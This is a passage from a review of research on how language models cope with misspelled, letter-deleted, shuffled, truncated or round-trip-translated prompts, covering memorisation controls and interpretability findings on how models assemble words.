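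The Korean study goes further and concludes that size gives no protection against errors inside syllables. Its main evidence is that the EXAONE model with 7.8 billion parameters lost 5.8 points when letters were swapped, while the 2.4-billion version lost 3.5. But the larger model still scored higher on the damaged questions (41.4% against 38.4%), and the two lost the same share of their above-chance accuracy when final consonants were missing. One pair of models is not enough to show that size never helps, especially as the results depend on the kind of error.

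Thinking before answering improved accuracy a lot when the damage was moderate. With 30% of words edited, thinking mode raised accuracy from 48.2% to 61.6% for Qwen3-30B and from 50.3% to 68.4% for Qwen3-235B. With all words shuffled, it lowered Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 71.6% to 58.0%, although DeepSeek still did better in its thinking mode. Two models are therefore best compared in the same mode, because otherwise the effect of thinking is mixed with the difference between the models.

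### Damaged instructions and repeated attempts

The experiments above damaged the question and kept the instructions clean. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) instead put errors into the English instructions for a translation task, leaving the text to be translated and the names of the languages intact. It tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 500 passages for each of three language pairs.

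Among the realistic errors, misspellings did the most harm, and simplified phrases typical of language learners did little. The original wording of the instructions affected scores more than most realistic errors in it did. Scores fell mainly because replies added unwanted text or used the wrong language, not because the translations got worse, except with GPT-4o-mini. Some models still translated correctly when people could not read the instructions, because the two language names and the source text were enough to identify the task.

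A test with damaged instructions can therefore overstate a model's robustness if the rest of the prompt shows what to do. It can also understate it if the scoring program rejects a good translation because of an extra sentence around it. Schmidtová and colleagues also cite Peters and Martins, who damaged the text to be translated and found GPT-3.5 surprisingly resilient, even with typos in 10 to 100% of the text's tokens. The older translation systems that Belinkov and Bisk tested were much less resilient.

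Asking a model the same question several times and taking the most common answer raises accuracy, but it does not remove the effect of typos. In *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists*, Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues (2025) had six open models answer mathematics questions up to 25 times each. Average accuracy rose from 65.8% with one attempt to 77.4% with 25, and most of the gain came from the first five. When the questions contained misspellings from Wikipedia, the models stayed about 8% below their clean results however many attempts they made. Some of that gap may come from the Wikipedia edits that change a word's meaning.

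Voting helps only when the correct answer is the most common one. Suppose a model answers a clean question correctly on 70% of attempts and gives the same wrong answer on the rest. A majority vote over 25 attempts will then be correct about 98% of the time. If a missing letter lowers the success rate to 40%, the majority will be correct only about 15% of the time, which is worse than a single attempt. Voting removes errors that vary between attempts, but if the model misreads a word the same way each time, it will repeat the same wrong answer.

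Alavi and colleagues used one model for all the votes on a question. Different models might misread different words, so combining their votes might correct errors, but this experiment did not test that.

### Rare but serious errors

Average accuracy does not show how bad the errors are. If a missing letter makes a model answer 71 or 7,200 instead of 72 to the pens question, either answer counts as one error, but only 7,200 would cause much trouble in a real order for pens.

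In the single-deletion experiments by Shi and colleagues, about one damaged copy in 818 led to a severe error. At that rate, a service that received a million messages a day, each missing one character, would make about 1,200 severe errors a day. The errors in the experiments may have involved as many as 18 of the 351 original sentences, about 5%. A test can easily miss such errors because a model may handle a sentence well after the loss of almost any letter but fail badly when one particular letter is removed.

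The rate comes from older translation models and may be very different for current language models. Measuring it for them would require testing a deletion at every position, which takes 76 copies of the pens question, or 15,200 copies for 200 questions of the same length. The tester would then have to read the wrong answers, or at least sort them by how far they are from the correct ones.

### Heavier deletion and newer models

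None of these experiments tested random deletion of 20, 30 or 50% of all characters. When Zhuo and colleagues used deletion alone, no word lost more than one letter. Randomly deleting 30% of characters would remove two or more letters from 47% of five-letter words. Such words are much harder to restore, so accuracy would probably fall further than it did in the single-deletion test. How much further is unknown. The four-edit scores can't be used to estimate it because those edits include wrong letters as well as missing ones.

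The models are also mostly from 2024 and 2025. The newest is Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a lighter model from 2026, which Lee and Lee tested on their Korean exam questions. It too lost more accuracy from errors inside syllables than from missing spaces. The largest models of 2026 may score much higher on damaged text than the models in these tables, especially where only one word fits the remaining letters and the context. Where a missing letter leaves several sensible readings with different answers, a stronger model can guess better or request the missing word, but it cannot determine the intended reading from the damaged text alone.

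## Right answers to prompts that have lost most of their words

A model can also give a right answer that its prompt no longer supports. Suppose deletion has reduced the pens question to "shop pens Monday half many Tuesday how many all". If a model still answers 72, it must have got the missing number, 48, from somewhere else, most likely from a copy of the question in its training data. A scoring program would mark this answer correct. So when accuracy stays level as more text is deleted, the model may be recalling or guessing answers instead of making sense of the damaged text.

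### Coding problems with words removed

Ismailov and Asanova found similarly steady accuracy on 50 problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. They first removed the worked examples and numerical limits from each problem, leaving a prose description and a few lines of starter code. They then deleted 10% of the description's remaining tokens at each of ten steps. After each step, the models wrote a Python program, which had to pass LeetCode's original tests. The researchers tested one version of each problem with the function's original descriptive name and another with the neutral name "solved".

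The study covers six models, but only GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash took the deletion test. To save money, the researchers gave the other three, all reasoning models, only the rewording tests described below. Before any deletion, models solved about 85 to 92% of the problems.

| Stage | Descriptive name kept | Name masked |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 1 to 7 | At least 80% correct; two models gained 2–4 points after steps 3–4 | Loss of 1–4 points per step |
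| Last steps | Still at least 80% | Sharp drop, reportedly once 80% of the words had gone |
| Overall rate given | 85% | 65% |

Ismailov and Asanova present the overall rates as results for prompts that had lost 90% of their text, but about 35% of the text remained even after the last step. The 65% figure also looks like an average over all steps, because accuracy with masked names had already collapsed by the last steps. The general pattern is clearer than the exact figures, and it shows that when the name was descriptive, removing most of the description barely reduced the models' accuracy.

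This test deletes tokens, not characters, so the surviving words are mostly intact. If every word had five letters, deleting 19% of a description's characters at random would leave about 35% of its words intact, the same share as deleting 65% of its words. But character deletion also leaves damaged versions of the other words, which can help or mislead a model. A good score on deleted words therefore doesn't predict a good score on deleted characters.

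### One word that reverses the task

In another test, Claude Sonnet 4 changed one word of the problem at a time, for example "max" to "min", up to ten times. The programs were still scored on the original tests, so a pass usually meant that the model had solved the old problem, not the new one. The pass rate was 46% with descriptive names and 34% with masked names. Ismailov and Asanova conclude that only 54% of programs with descriptive names responded to the change.

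The 54% figure is only a rough measure. A program can fail the old tests because of an ordinary bug, and some changed problems may still fit the old tests, as the researchers acknowledge. The figure also appears to be an average over one to ten changes. By the tenth change, the pass rate was below 30% for most models, so the figure for a single change was probably lower than 54%.

Reasoning models did no better. In a related test, Claude replaced ordinary words with obscure technical terms, and the reasoning models gave the solution to the original problem 4 points more often than the others. One problem asked for the number of segments in a text, defined as unbroken runs of "non-space characters". When "characters" became "phonemes" or "morphemes", every model still split the text at the spaces. A programmer might reasonably do the same, since the new wording makes little sense, so this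 result is weaker evidence than results from changing "max" to "min".

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner version of this test in *The Riddle Riddle*. In one familiar riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is no trick. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9% on 30 original riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. The 100 people tested averaged 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered ones, so the altered riddles were not inherently harder.

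The models' memory of the riddles helps explain the difference. Given the first 40% of each original riddle, models could recite up to 43% of them almost word for word. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. None of the models used an extended thinking mode, which might have reduced the errors.

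Models can make the same mistake on factual questions. *LastingBench* (2025) rewrote questions to contradict the originals and allowed "I don't know" as a reply. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, still gave the original answer to 40% of the rewritten questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions about linked facts.

### How much models remember

Cutting off the end of a question shows whether a model can supply the rest from memory. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 80%, 60% or 40% of mathematics problems and let them continue. One problem was to count the integers n greater than 1 for which 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B restored the rest of the question and gave the right answer, 7.

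The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over 16 attempts per problem. MATH-500 is a widely used set of 500 problems. The 2025 edition of AIME and the version of LiveMathBench used here are newer than the Qwen model.

| Model and problems | Whole question | First 80% | First 60% | First 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 68.5 | 57.3 | 45.5 | 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | 18.3 | 13.8 | 14.6 | 14.2 |
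| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2025 | 6.9 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench | 9.5 | 7.6 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 39.6 | 24.8 | 14.2 | 6.8 |

Given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model kept two-thirds of its accuracy. It also reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems, but for none in AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench. The two AIME editions make the best comparison, because LiveMathBench was so hard that the model scored low even with the full text. Given 40% of the text, the model kept over three-quarters of its accuracy on AIME 2024 and lost all of it on AIME 2025. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so lucky guesses are rare. However, each edition has only 30 problems, and 14.2% is about four of them.

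Wu and colleagues emphasise the contrast with the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which answered just 2.4% of the MATH-500 problems from their first 60%. That model solved only 1.6% of the complete problems in the same format, so we can infer little about memory from its low score. The instruction-tuned version in the table is a fairer comparison. It kept about a third of its accuracy with 60% of the text, which suggests that some questions can be answered without the rest, unless this model had also seen them.

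The results above come from plain text, which a model naturally continues. Wrapping the partial MATH-500 problems in the chat format, with markers around the user's message, lowered the Qwen model's accuracy at 60% from 53.6% to 20.2% under greedy decoding. Its accuracy on complete questions also fell, from 72.2% to 50.6%. A tester who uses only a chat interface may therefore underestimate how much a model remembers.

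Models recall answers best for problems that many people have discussed. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks* (2026), models sometimes answered problems from Project Euler, a numbered collection of mathematical programming problems, with programs that only returned a fixed number. That number was the published answer in 44.3% of cases for problems 1 to 100, but in only 0.1% from problem 401 onwards. The greater difficulty of the later problems doesn't explain the gap on its own, because these programs did no calculation in either range.

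Larger models also memorize test material. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives this as one reason for abandoning a popular test of software repair. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

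A model that remembers a question may also be able to solve it without remembering it. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested 14 models on medical exam questions. The strongest models could reconstruct about one in four hidden questions from the answer options alone, but their accuracy held up on the questions they could not reconstruct. The result also shows a weakness in tests that damage only the question, because a model may be able to identify the question from the intact options.

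### Function names and clues in the remaining text

In the LeetCode experiment, masking the function name lowered the overall pass rate from 85% to 65%. The drop shows that names matter, but there are at least two possible reasons. A name such as "countSegments" nearly states the task, so even a programmer who had never seen LeetCode could make a good guess from it. The name could also help a model recall a stored solution. Masking was incomplete because it left the class name "Solution" and the function's inputs, which may have identified the prompt as a LeetCode problem.

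Some prompts stay solvable because they contain the same information more than once. Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, removed a single requirement from programming problems and tested ten models. On HumanEval, a set of short problems, the removal fixed 40 programs for every 100 it broke. On LiveCodeBench, whose problems include examples, limits and format rules, it fixed and broke almost equal numbers.

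One altered HumanEval problem shows how an example can replace a missing instruction. The original task was to insert a number between every two neighbouring items of a list. The altered version lacked the instruction on where to insert the number but kept an example in which inserting 4 into [1, 2, 3] gives [1, 4, 2, 4, 3]. A model can work out the rule from that example without having seen the problem before.

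Akli and colleagues also found that removing a detail can help a model. In one LiveCodeBench problem, a limit on road lengths seemed to steer the model towards the wrong method, and the model solved the problem once the limit was removed. Many LiveCodeBench results flipped between right and wrong, but the gains and losses were equal, so the overall score did not change.

These findings explain only part of the LeetCode result. Ismailov and Asanova had already removed the examples and limits, and they deleted far more than one requirement. Missing details did much more harm on other tasks. In *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), ambiguous requirements greatly reduced every model's accuracy, which improved when the models could ask for clarification.

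Accuracy that stays stable when prompts are altered can be a sign of either generalisation or memorisation. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) uses sensitivity to altered prompts to gauge memorisation, and concludes that most code models generalise well on basic tasks, where their sensitivity was relatively low. But a model that can recall a solution from a few words will also show low sensitivity. Recall probably explains much of the LeetCode result, because the site's problems and solutions are so widely available, but measuring how much would require a matching set of new problems.

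### Controls for recall and guessing

Changing the numbers is often enough to make a mathematics question new. If the shop sells 86 pens on Monday, the answer to the pens question becomes 129, and a model that recalls 72 is wrong. For programming, the tester needs problems written after the model's training data ends. *DSEffi-Bench* (2026), a test of data-analysis code, compared tasks from before and after June 2024 and found that pass rates fell by only 3.5% on average. This is weak evidence against memorisation, because there were only 96 newer tasks and some models had probably trained on data from after that date. The old and new questions should also be about equally hard, so that the model has similar accuracy on both before the prompts are altered.

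In coding problems, the tester should replace the title, function name and any descriptive input names with neutral ones. Running a version with no description also helps. If a model solves 60% of problems from the starter code alone and 65% with a third of the description, the remaining words add only about 5 points. For multiple-choice tests, the equivalent is to show only the answer options.

Changing "half as many" to "twice as many" in the pens question changes the answer from 72 to 144. The tester should count new correct answers, old answers and other errors separately, because 72 suggests recall while 134 suggests faulty arithmetic. Programming questions need new tests that the old solution fails, and someone has to check each changed question like any other altered question.

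A test should give a model credit for noticing that a question lacks the information needed to answer it. The models in the LeetCode experiment had to return code, so they could not ask for the missing details. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) instead asked models to reply "I don't know" with an explanation when a mathematics problem could not be solved, and counted this as correct. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) distinguishes five kinds of reply and treats a question or a conditional answer as better than a general refusal. The table applies these categories to "A shop sells 48 pens on Monday and some on Tuesday. How many in all?", with a suggested score for each.

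| Reply | Kind | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | Invented information | 0 |
| 72, assuming it sold half as many on Tuesday | Stated assumption | ½ |
| I don't know | Refusal without a reason | ½ |
| 48 plus the number sold on Tuesday | Conditional answer | 1 |
| How many did it sell on Tuesday? | Request for information | 1 |

A test should mix unanswerable questions with complete ones, because otherwise a model that always refuses would score well. Encouraging models to admit that information is missing need not make them worse at solving problems. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), a Qwen3 model solved 86.9% of hard mathematics problems at least once in eight attempts after training on questions with missing information, up from 86.4% before.

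Asking the same question repeatedly is a poor substitute for these controls, because a model can answer consistently even when the prompt doesn't contain enough information. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3 on programming tasks with missing, ambiguous or contradictory requirements. The models often chose the same wrong interpretation every time. One task asked for the maximum of a list containing whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude always returned the largest number of any kind, while the hidden tests expected the largest whole number. On MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, these consistent errors affected over 10% of the original tasks and more than half of the tasks in some deliberately underspecified versions.

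## Why models cope with some damage and not with missing letters

Many larger models lose little accuracy when researchers change the tokens but leave the spelling correct. This tests a common explanation for errors on misspelled text, that a typo replaces a familiar token with several unfamiliar ones. Missing letters do more harm than changed tokens, probably because the model has to infer the letters from context.

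### Correct spelling in unusual tokens

To isolate the effect of tokenization, Zhuo and colleagues gave models clean GSM8K problems in which every character was a separate token. A second test used the random cuts inside words described earlier. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Normal tokens | One token per character | Words cut at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1 | 91.4 | 93.5 |
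| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6 | 88.3 | 93.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.9 | 86.4 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.8 | 69.6 | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.9 | 24.0 | – |

Qwen3-30B lost 2.7 points when all the text was split into single characters, but 46 points when 30% of the words had the four edits described earlier. The first test changed only the tokens, so it is causal evidence that unusual tokens alone explain little of this model's loss on damaged problems. Zhuo and colleagues considered random cuts a harder test because a model first has to infer which letters each piece contains, but these cuts did almost no harm.

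The smallest model lost more than half of its accuracy, so the token explanation may still hold for weaker models. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast on four sets of multiple-choice questions. With single-character tokens, Qwen2.5-7B lost 2 to 9 points and Llama-3.2-3B lost 31 to 36. Factors other than size also matter, since an early 7-billion-parameter Mistral model fell from 83.5% to 25.1% on one set, close to chance for four options.

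Tokens do matter when the tokenizer merges an inserted "A" with its neighbours. With one "A" inserted after every character, accuracy was 3.2%, much lower than with two. The anomaly disappeared when Zhuo and colleagues forced each character of the same text into its own token.

Invisible characters are a less reliable control than clean text because they add noise and also break up the tokens. Accuracy was 67.1% when Zhuo and colleagues repeated a single invisible character, but 2.2% when they drew from 256 different ones. Both versions separate the letters of a word, so the difference must come from the variety of the noise.

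### Letters that context has to replace

The alternative explanation is that deletion removes evidence about which word the writer meant. Suppose each letter had a 10% chance of deletion and the damaged text contains "cot". The original may have been "cot", or it may have been "coat" with the "a" missing. A reader can compare the two with

P(word | remaining letters) ∝ P(word | context) × P(remaining letters | word),

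where ∝ means "is proportional to". All three letters of "cot" survive with probability 0.9³, or 0.729. The chance that "coat" loses exactly its "a" is 0.1 × 0.9³, or 0.0729. The context must therefore favour "coat" by more than ten to one before it becomes the better guess. "He buttoned his cot" easily meets that condition. "They bought a cot for the baby" does not, and even a perfect reader would choose "cot" when the original was "coat".

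Shuffling a word's letters preserves more information than deleting one. The letters of "tcao" spell only "coat" or "taco", and the rest of the sentence will almost always make clear which is right. A deleted letter is missing from the input, so even a model that reads bytes instead of tokens would have to guess it.

This explanation fits the earlier finding that deletion did more harm than the other three edits. Zhuo and colleagues found further support when they told Qwen3-30B to write a clean version of each problem before solving it. With 30% of words shuffled, this raised accuracy from 71.6% to 76.0%. With the four edits applied to 30% of words, accuracy rose only from 48.2% to 48.7%, and with edits to half the words it fell from 29.5% to 25.3%. Rewriting seems to help when all the letters are present, but it can't restore missing ones.

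Without that instruction, the model still rewrote most of the edited problems. At the 30% setting, 67% of its responses contained a rewrite that an automatic check judged correct, and 70% of these reached the right answer. Another 30% contained a faulty rewrite, and only 4% of these reached the right answer. This doesn't show that rewriting a problem correctly helps the model solve it, because lightly damaged problems are easier both to rewrite and to solve.

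Even when all the letters are present, a model must be able to identify the word from them. The smaller Qwen3 models failed on most fully shuffled problems, although these kept every letter.

### GPT-4 and scrambled sentences

Strong performance on shuffled letters first attracted attention with GPT-4. Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023), in *Unnatural Error Correction*, scrambled sentences from news stories published between March and August 2023, which the models were unlikely to have memorized. They left numerals intact and asked each model to restore the original. Their recovery rate compares edit distances, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another:

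recovery rate = (D_scrambled − D_restored) / D_scrambled,

where each D is the total distance from the original sentences. (The printed formula reverses the two terms in the numerator, which would make every improvement negative.) With all the letters in each word scrambled, the sentences were about 135 edits from the originals on average. GPT-4 reduced this to about 5, a recovery rate of 96%, while GPT-3.5-turbo reduced it to about 37, a rate of 73%.

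Cao and colleagues also asked the models questions about the scrambled sentences. From each model's score, they subtracted its accuracy when random letters replaced the text, which removes most of the effect of guessing and prior knowledge. By this measure, GPT-4 kept 87.8% of its performance.

In a further test, Cao and colleagues scrambled all but two letters of each word. Models usually did best when the two fixed letters were the first and last, and worst when they were chosen at random. The first letter mattered more than the last. These results suggest that protecting the first and last letters from deletion probably makes a deletion test easier for models, as it does for people.

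Cao and colleagues suggested that GPT-4's ability to handle scrambled text might come from training on text with many errors, from training tasks that involve repairing text, or from the model's size. When they trained Llama-2-13B further on partly scrambled Wikipedia articles, it handled scrambled text better, while training on the original articles mostly made little difference. Exposure to errors can therefore produce some of this ability, but this does not show how GPT-4 acquired it. The researchers did not test deletion.

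### How early layers assemble words

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which updates every token's hidden state, a long list of numbers. In each layer, attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward step then transforms each token's numbers separately. Researchers can get correlational evidence by reading what information these numbers contain, and causal evidence by changing them and observing the result.

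In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) examined the hidden states of Llama-2-7B. They split words that normally form one token into two to five pieces each and fed them to the model after 100 tokens of ordinary context. At each layer, they checked which entry in the model's vocabulary was closest to the hidden state of the last piece.

| Change to the word | Original word is closest, best layer | Original word is closest in at least one layer |
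|---|---|---|
| Split into pieces, spelling intact | over 80% | 93.2% |
| Two letters swapped, one deleted or one inserted | about 40% | 66% |

Both groups had unusual tokens, but the model recovered the original word about twice as often when the spelling was intact. This is the closest internal parallel to the difference between splitting words and damaging them. The second row combines three kinds of typo, so the effect of deletion alone is unknown.

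*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) reports another sign that models assemble tokens into words. In the early layers of two Llama models, the hidden state of a word's last token loses information about the word's separate tokens, which suggests that a representation of the whole word replaces that information.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, provide causal evidence for how this happens. They compared pairs of split words that shared a piece, such as "po" + "or" and "err" + "or". Llama-2-7B reconstructed "poor" well from its pieces but "error" badly. They copied the attention output at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run and changed nothing else. Across 6,409 such pairs, making this swap in the second of the model's 32 layers moved the final hidden state an average of 53% of the way towards the successful word.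 The same swap between ordinary two-word phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat" had about an eighth of the effect.

When two words shared their first piece instead, as in "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", swapping the attention output closed 1% of the gap, and swapping the feed-forward output closed 53%. Attention therefore carries information from the first piece to the last, and the feed-forward step combines the two.

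Assembly can fail even when no letter is missing. Splitting "advanced" into "ad" + "vanced" led to nearly the same predictions as the whole word, but splitting it into "advance" + "d" led to continuations such as "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had started a new word. The surrounding words in a full question can often make up for such a failure, which may explain why random cuts barely lowered accuracy on GSM8K. Busigin and Pinter used only correctly spelled words, so their experiments do not show what these layers do with "advnced".

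Yang and colleagues tested whether models need the assembled words to answer questions. They fed the models text as single characters and removed from each word's hidden states the component that corresponds to the whole word. Accuracy fell sharply when the removal began in early layers and hardly at all when it began in late ones. When they instead stopped the letters of each word from attending to one another in early layers, both word recovery and accuracy fell.

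These results are causal, but the comparison between early and late layers isn't entirely even, because both changes continued to the last layer and starting earlier therefore altered more layers. The share of words recovered is also a poor guide to robustness across model families. On one set of questions, Llama-3.2-3B recovered 70% of the original tokens at its best layer and lost 36 points, while Qwen2.5-7B recovered 54% and lost only 2. Longer tokens were usually harder to recover. In Qwen2.5-7B, recovery fell from 86% for two-character tokens to 39% for those with five or more characters, and random deletion is also most likely to damage long words.

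### Neurons and heads that respond to typos

*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* looked for neurons (single values inside the feed-forward step) and attention heads (the separate units that carry out attention) that react specifically to typos. The models had to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" from "a young swan". The researchers inserted a random letter or digit into an important word of the definition. As a control, they split the correctly spelled word into the same number of tokens as the misspelling. A neuron's score was its average activation on the typo minus the higher of its activations on the clean and split versions.

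The researchers counted the 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores as typo neurons. Gemma 2 had many in its early layers, while Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 had many in their late layers. All three families also had many in the middle layers, where models use wider context. The researchers also compared how widely each attention head spread its attention with and without typos, and selected the 1.5% of heads that changed most. Most of these spread their attention more widely when there was a typo.

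The researchers then switched off the selected parts and compared the effect with that of switching off the same number of randomly chosen parts. The table shows accuracy in percent. In the typo rows, each definition contains one typo.

| Gemma 2 model and input | All parts on | Random neurons off | Typo neurons off | Random heads off | Typo heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, clean | 100 | 98 | 84 | 87 | 81 |
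| 2B, typo | 86 | 87 | 73 | 80 | 75 |
| 9B, clean | 100 | 99 | 93 | 80 | 89 |
| 9B, typo | 93 | 96 | 90 | 76 | 81 |
| 27B, clean | 100 | 98 | 96 | 35 | 69 |
| 27B, typo | 95 | 94 | 91 | 33 | 67 |

Switching off typo neurons did more harm than switching off random ones, which is causal evidence that the models use them. But in the smallest model, accuracy fell by 16 points on clean text and 13 on text with typos, so the neurons do more than repair spelling. The evidence for special typo heads is weaker, because switching off random heads did more harm in the two larger models. However, the researchers ran each experiment only once, and the random choice may have included an essential head.

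The selection method cannot distinguish neurons that repair a typo from neurons that the typo disturbs. The typos were also all insertions, which leave every original letter in place, so the same parts might help much less with deletions.

Lee and Lee studied deleted letters in Korean. They trained a simple classifier to recognise questions with typos from a model's hidden states, then tested it on a kind of typo it had not been trained on. The score was the probability that the classifier ranks a random damaged question above a random clean one, with 0.5 meaning chance. Averaged over four kinds of typo, the score ranged from 0.905 to 0.943 across the four models. Missing final consonants were the hardest kind to detect in every model, with scores from 0.843 to 0.922. This is unsurprising, since the damaged syllables still look like normal Korean.

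Lee and Lee also found that typos changed the hidden states in a different direction from the one that separates wrong answers from right answers on clean questions. A typo thus does not simply make the question resemble a hard one. These results are correlational, so they show that a model's hidden states contain information about the damage, but not that the model uses it to find the missing letter.

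### The position-encoding hypothesis

Zhuo and colleagues suggest that rotary position encoding helps models read shuffled words. It rotates the numbers used in attention by an angle that depends on a token's position, so that attention between two tokens depends on the distance between them. Zhuo and colleagues propose that, because shuffled letters stay close together, attention can group them and reassemble the word regardless of their order.

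The paper does not test this hypothesis and acknowledges that it did not trace the models' robustness to any component. All the models in its comparison use rotary encoding, yet their accuracy with every word shuffled ranged from 0.8% to 90.4%. Rotary encoding may be necessary for good performance, but it cannot explain those differences. A proper test would train two models that differ only in their position encoding and give both the same shuffled text.

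Other research makes it plausible that position encoding plays a role. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) describes position information as important for joining tokens into words. Busigin and Pinter found that models with rotary encoding assembled words over one to five layers, while models that learn a separate code for each position took five to ten. But the models differed in other ways too, and the pieces of each word were in the correct order, so this comparison doesn't test the hypothesis about shuffling.

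### When measures of damage disagree

Researchers who study damage inside a model often measure how well it predicts text, not whether it answers questions correctly. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that such measures can disagree. The researchers damaged 300 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, in six ways: random characters, keyboard typos, random tokens, random words, synonyms and shuffled tokens. They did not test deletion. They used four versions of GPT-2, which dates from 2019, and two Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

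One measure was output divergence, the edit distance between a model's continuations of the clean and damaged text, divided by the length of the longer one. The other was negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is higher when the model predicts a text less well:

NLL = −(1/T) × Σ log P(tokenₜ | earlier tokens),

where T is the number of tokens. The table shows results for the smallest GPT-2 when random characters replaced some of the originals.

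| Characters replaced | Output divergence | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.000 | 3.917 |
| 5% | 0.544 | 6.096 |
| 30% | 0.883 | 7.213 |
| 50% | 0.932 | 6.732 |

As damage rose from 30% to 50%, the continuations moved further from the clean version, but NLL improved. The model gave each token a typical probability of about 1 in 1,360 at 30% and 1 in 840 at 50%, compared with 1 in 50 on clean text. Keyboard typos produced the same reversal. The improvement probably came from how damaged text is tokenized, not from better understanding. Heavily damaged words break into many short tokens, and it is easier to predict one of several dozen characters than one of tens of thousands of tokens. Chan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

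Chan and colleagues compared hidden states on clean and damaged text using centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two sets of hidden states are arranged. Random characters and keyboard typos gave the lowest similarity. However, these changes also alter the number of tokens, so tokens at the same position in the two texts may belong to different words. They acknowledge that this mismatch partly explains the low similarity.

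Random and shuffled tokens leave the token count unchanged, so Chan and colleagues could replace the output of one GPT-2 attention head at a time with its output on clean text and measure how much of the damage this repaired. Each replacement is a causal test of that head. Replacing heads that tend to copy tokens to the output repaired more of the damage. For random tokens, with damage measured by NLL, the rank correlation between copying and repair was 0.73 after accounting for a head's layer and the size of its weights. This is a correlation across 144 heads, and Chan and colleagues do not claim that copying itself causes the repair.

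A deletion test could produce the same kind of reversal in NLL, because missing letters also break words into shorter tokens. To test whether a model still understands a damaged question, testers should therefore score its answers and use NLL only as a supplement.

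## How models answer questions that have been translated out and back

Round-trip translation normally produces correctly spelled text, so a model doesn't have to restore damaged words before it answers. In the few published tests, one round trip through Chinese lowered accuracy by less than five percentage points, although a larger share of individual answers changed. The drops in accuracy have several possible causes that are hard to separate.

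### English questions returned from Chinese

Lin and colleagues wanted to know whether translated benchmarks still contain traces of the original English that help models find the answer. They reasoned that round-trip translation would remove some of these traces and so lower accuracy.

Besides the 228 MMLU questions, the study used 100 from Belebele, a reading comprehension test available in 122 language variants. Belebele also has a Chinese version, so the DeepSeek model again only had to translate the questions back. The tested models had to reply with a single letter.

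| Test and model | Questions | Original | Returned | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, GPT-4o | 209 | 81.8% | 78.9% | 10 | 4 |
| MMLU, GPT-4o-mini | 209 | 74.6% | 74.2% | 11 | 10 |
| MMLU, GPT-5.4-mini | 169 | 87.6% | 82.8% | 12 | 4 |
| Belebele, GPT-4o | 87 | 97.7% | 95.4% | 2 | 0 |
| Belebele, GPT-4o-mini | 87 | 95.4% | 95.4% | 2 | 2 |
| Belebele, GPT-5.4-mini | 82 | 97.6% | 96.3% | 2 | 1 |

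GPT-4o's 14 flips on MMLU would split at least this unevenly by chance about 18% of the time, according to the paired test explained earlier. GPT-4o-mini had 21 flips, but nearly all of them cancelled out in its accuracy, leaving a net loss of only one question. Without a second run of the original questions, we can't tell how many of these flips would have happened anyway.

Lin and colleagues pooled the results by resampling whole questions, as described earlier, and found a drop of 2.2 points, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 4.4. This result depends on GPT-5.4-mini, which gave no readable letter for about 14% of the original MMLU questions and 13% of their round-trip translations. The replies were empty, probably because the model used up its output allowance while reasoning. If harder questions needed more reasoning, the 169 remaining questions were easier than average.

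Without GPT-5.4-mini, the drop was 1.5 points and the interval ran from −0.8 to 3.9, which is compatible with both no effect and a drop of almost four points.

### What the BLEU cut-off removes

Before scoring, Lin and colleagues excluded every returned question with a BLEU score below 0.30, which removed 15 of the 228 MMLU questions and 13 of the 100 from Belebele. BLEU compares runs of words in the returned text with those in the original:

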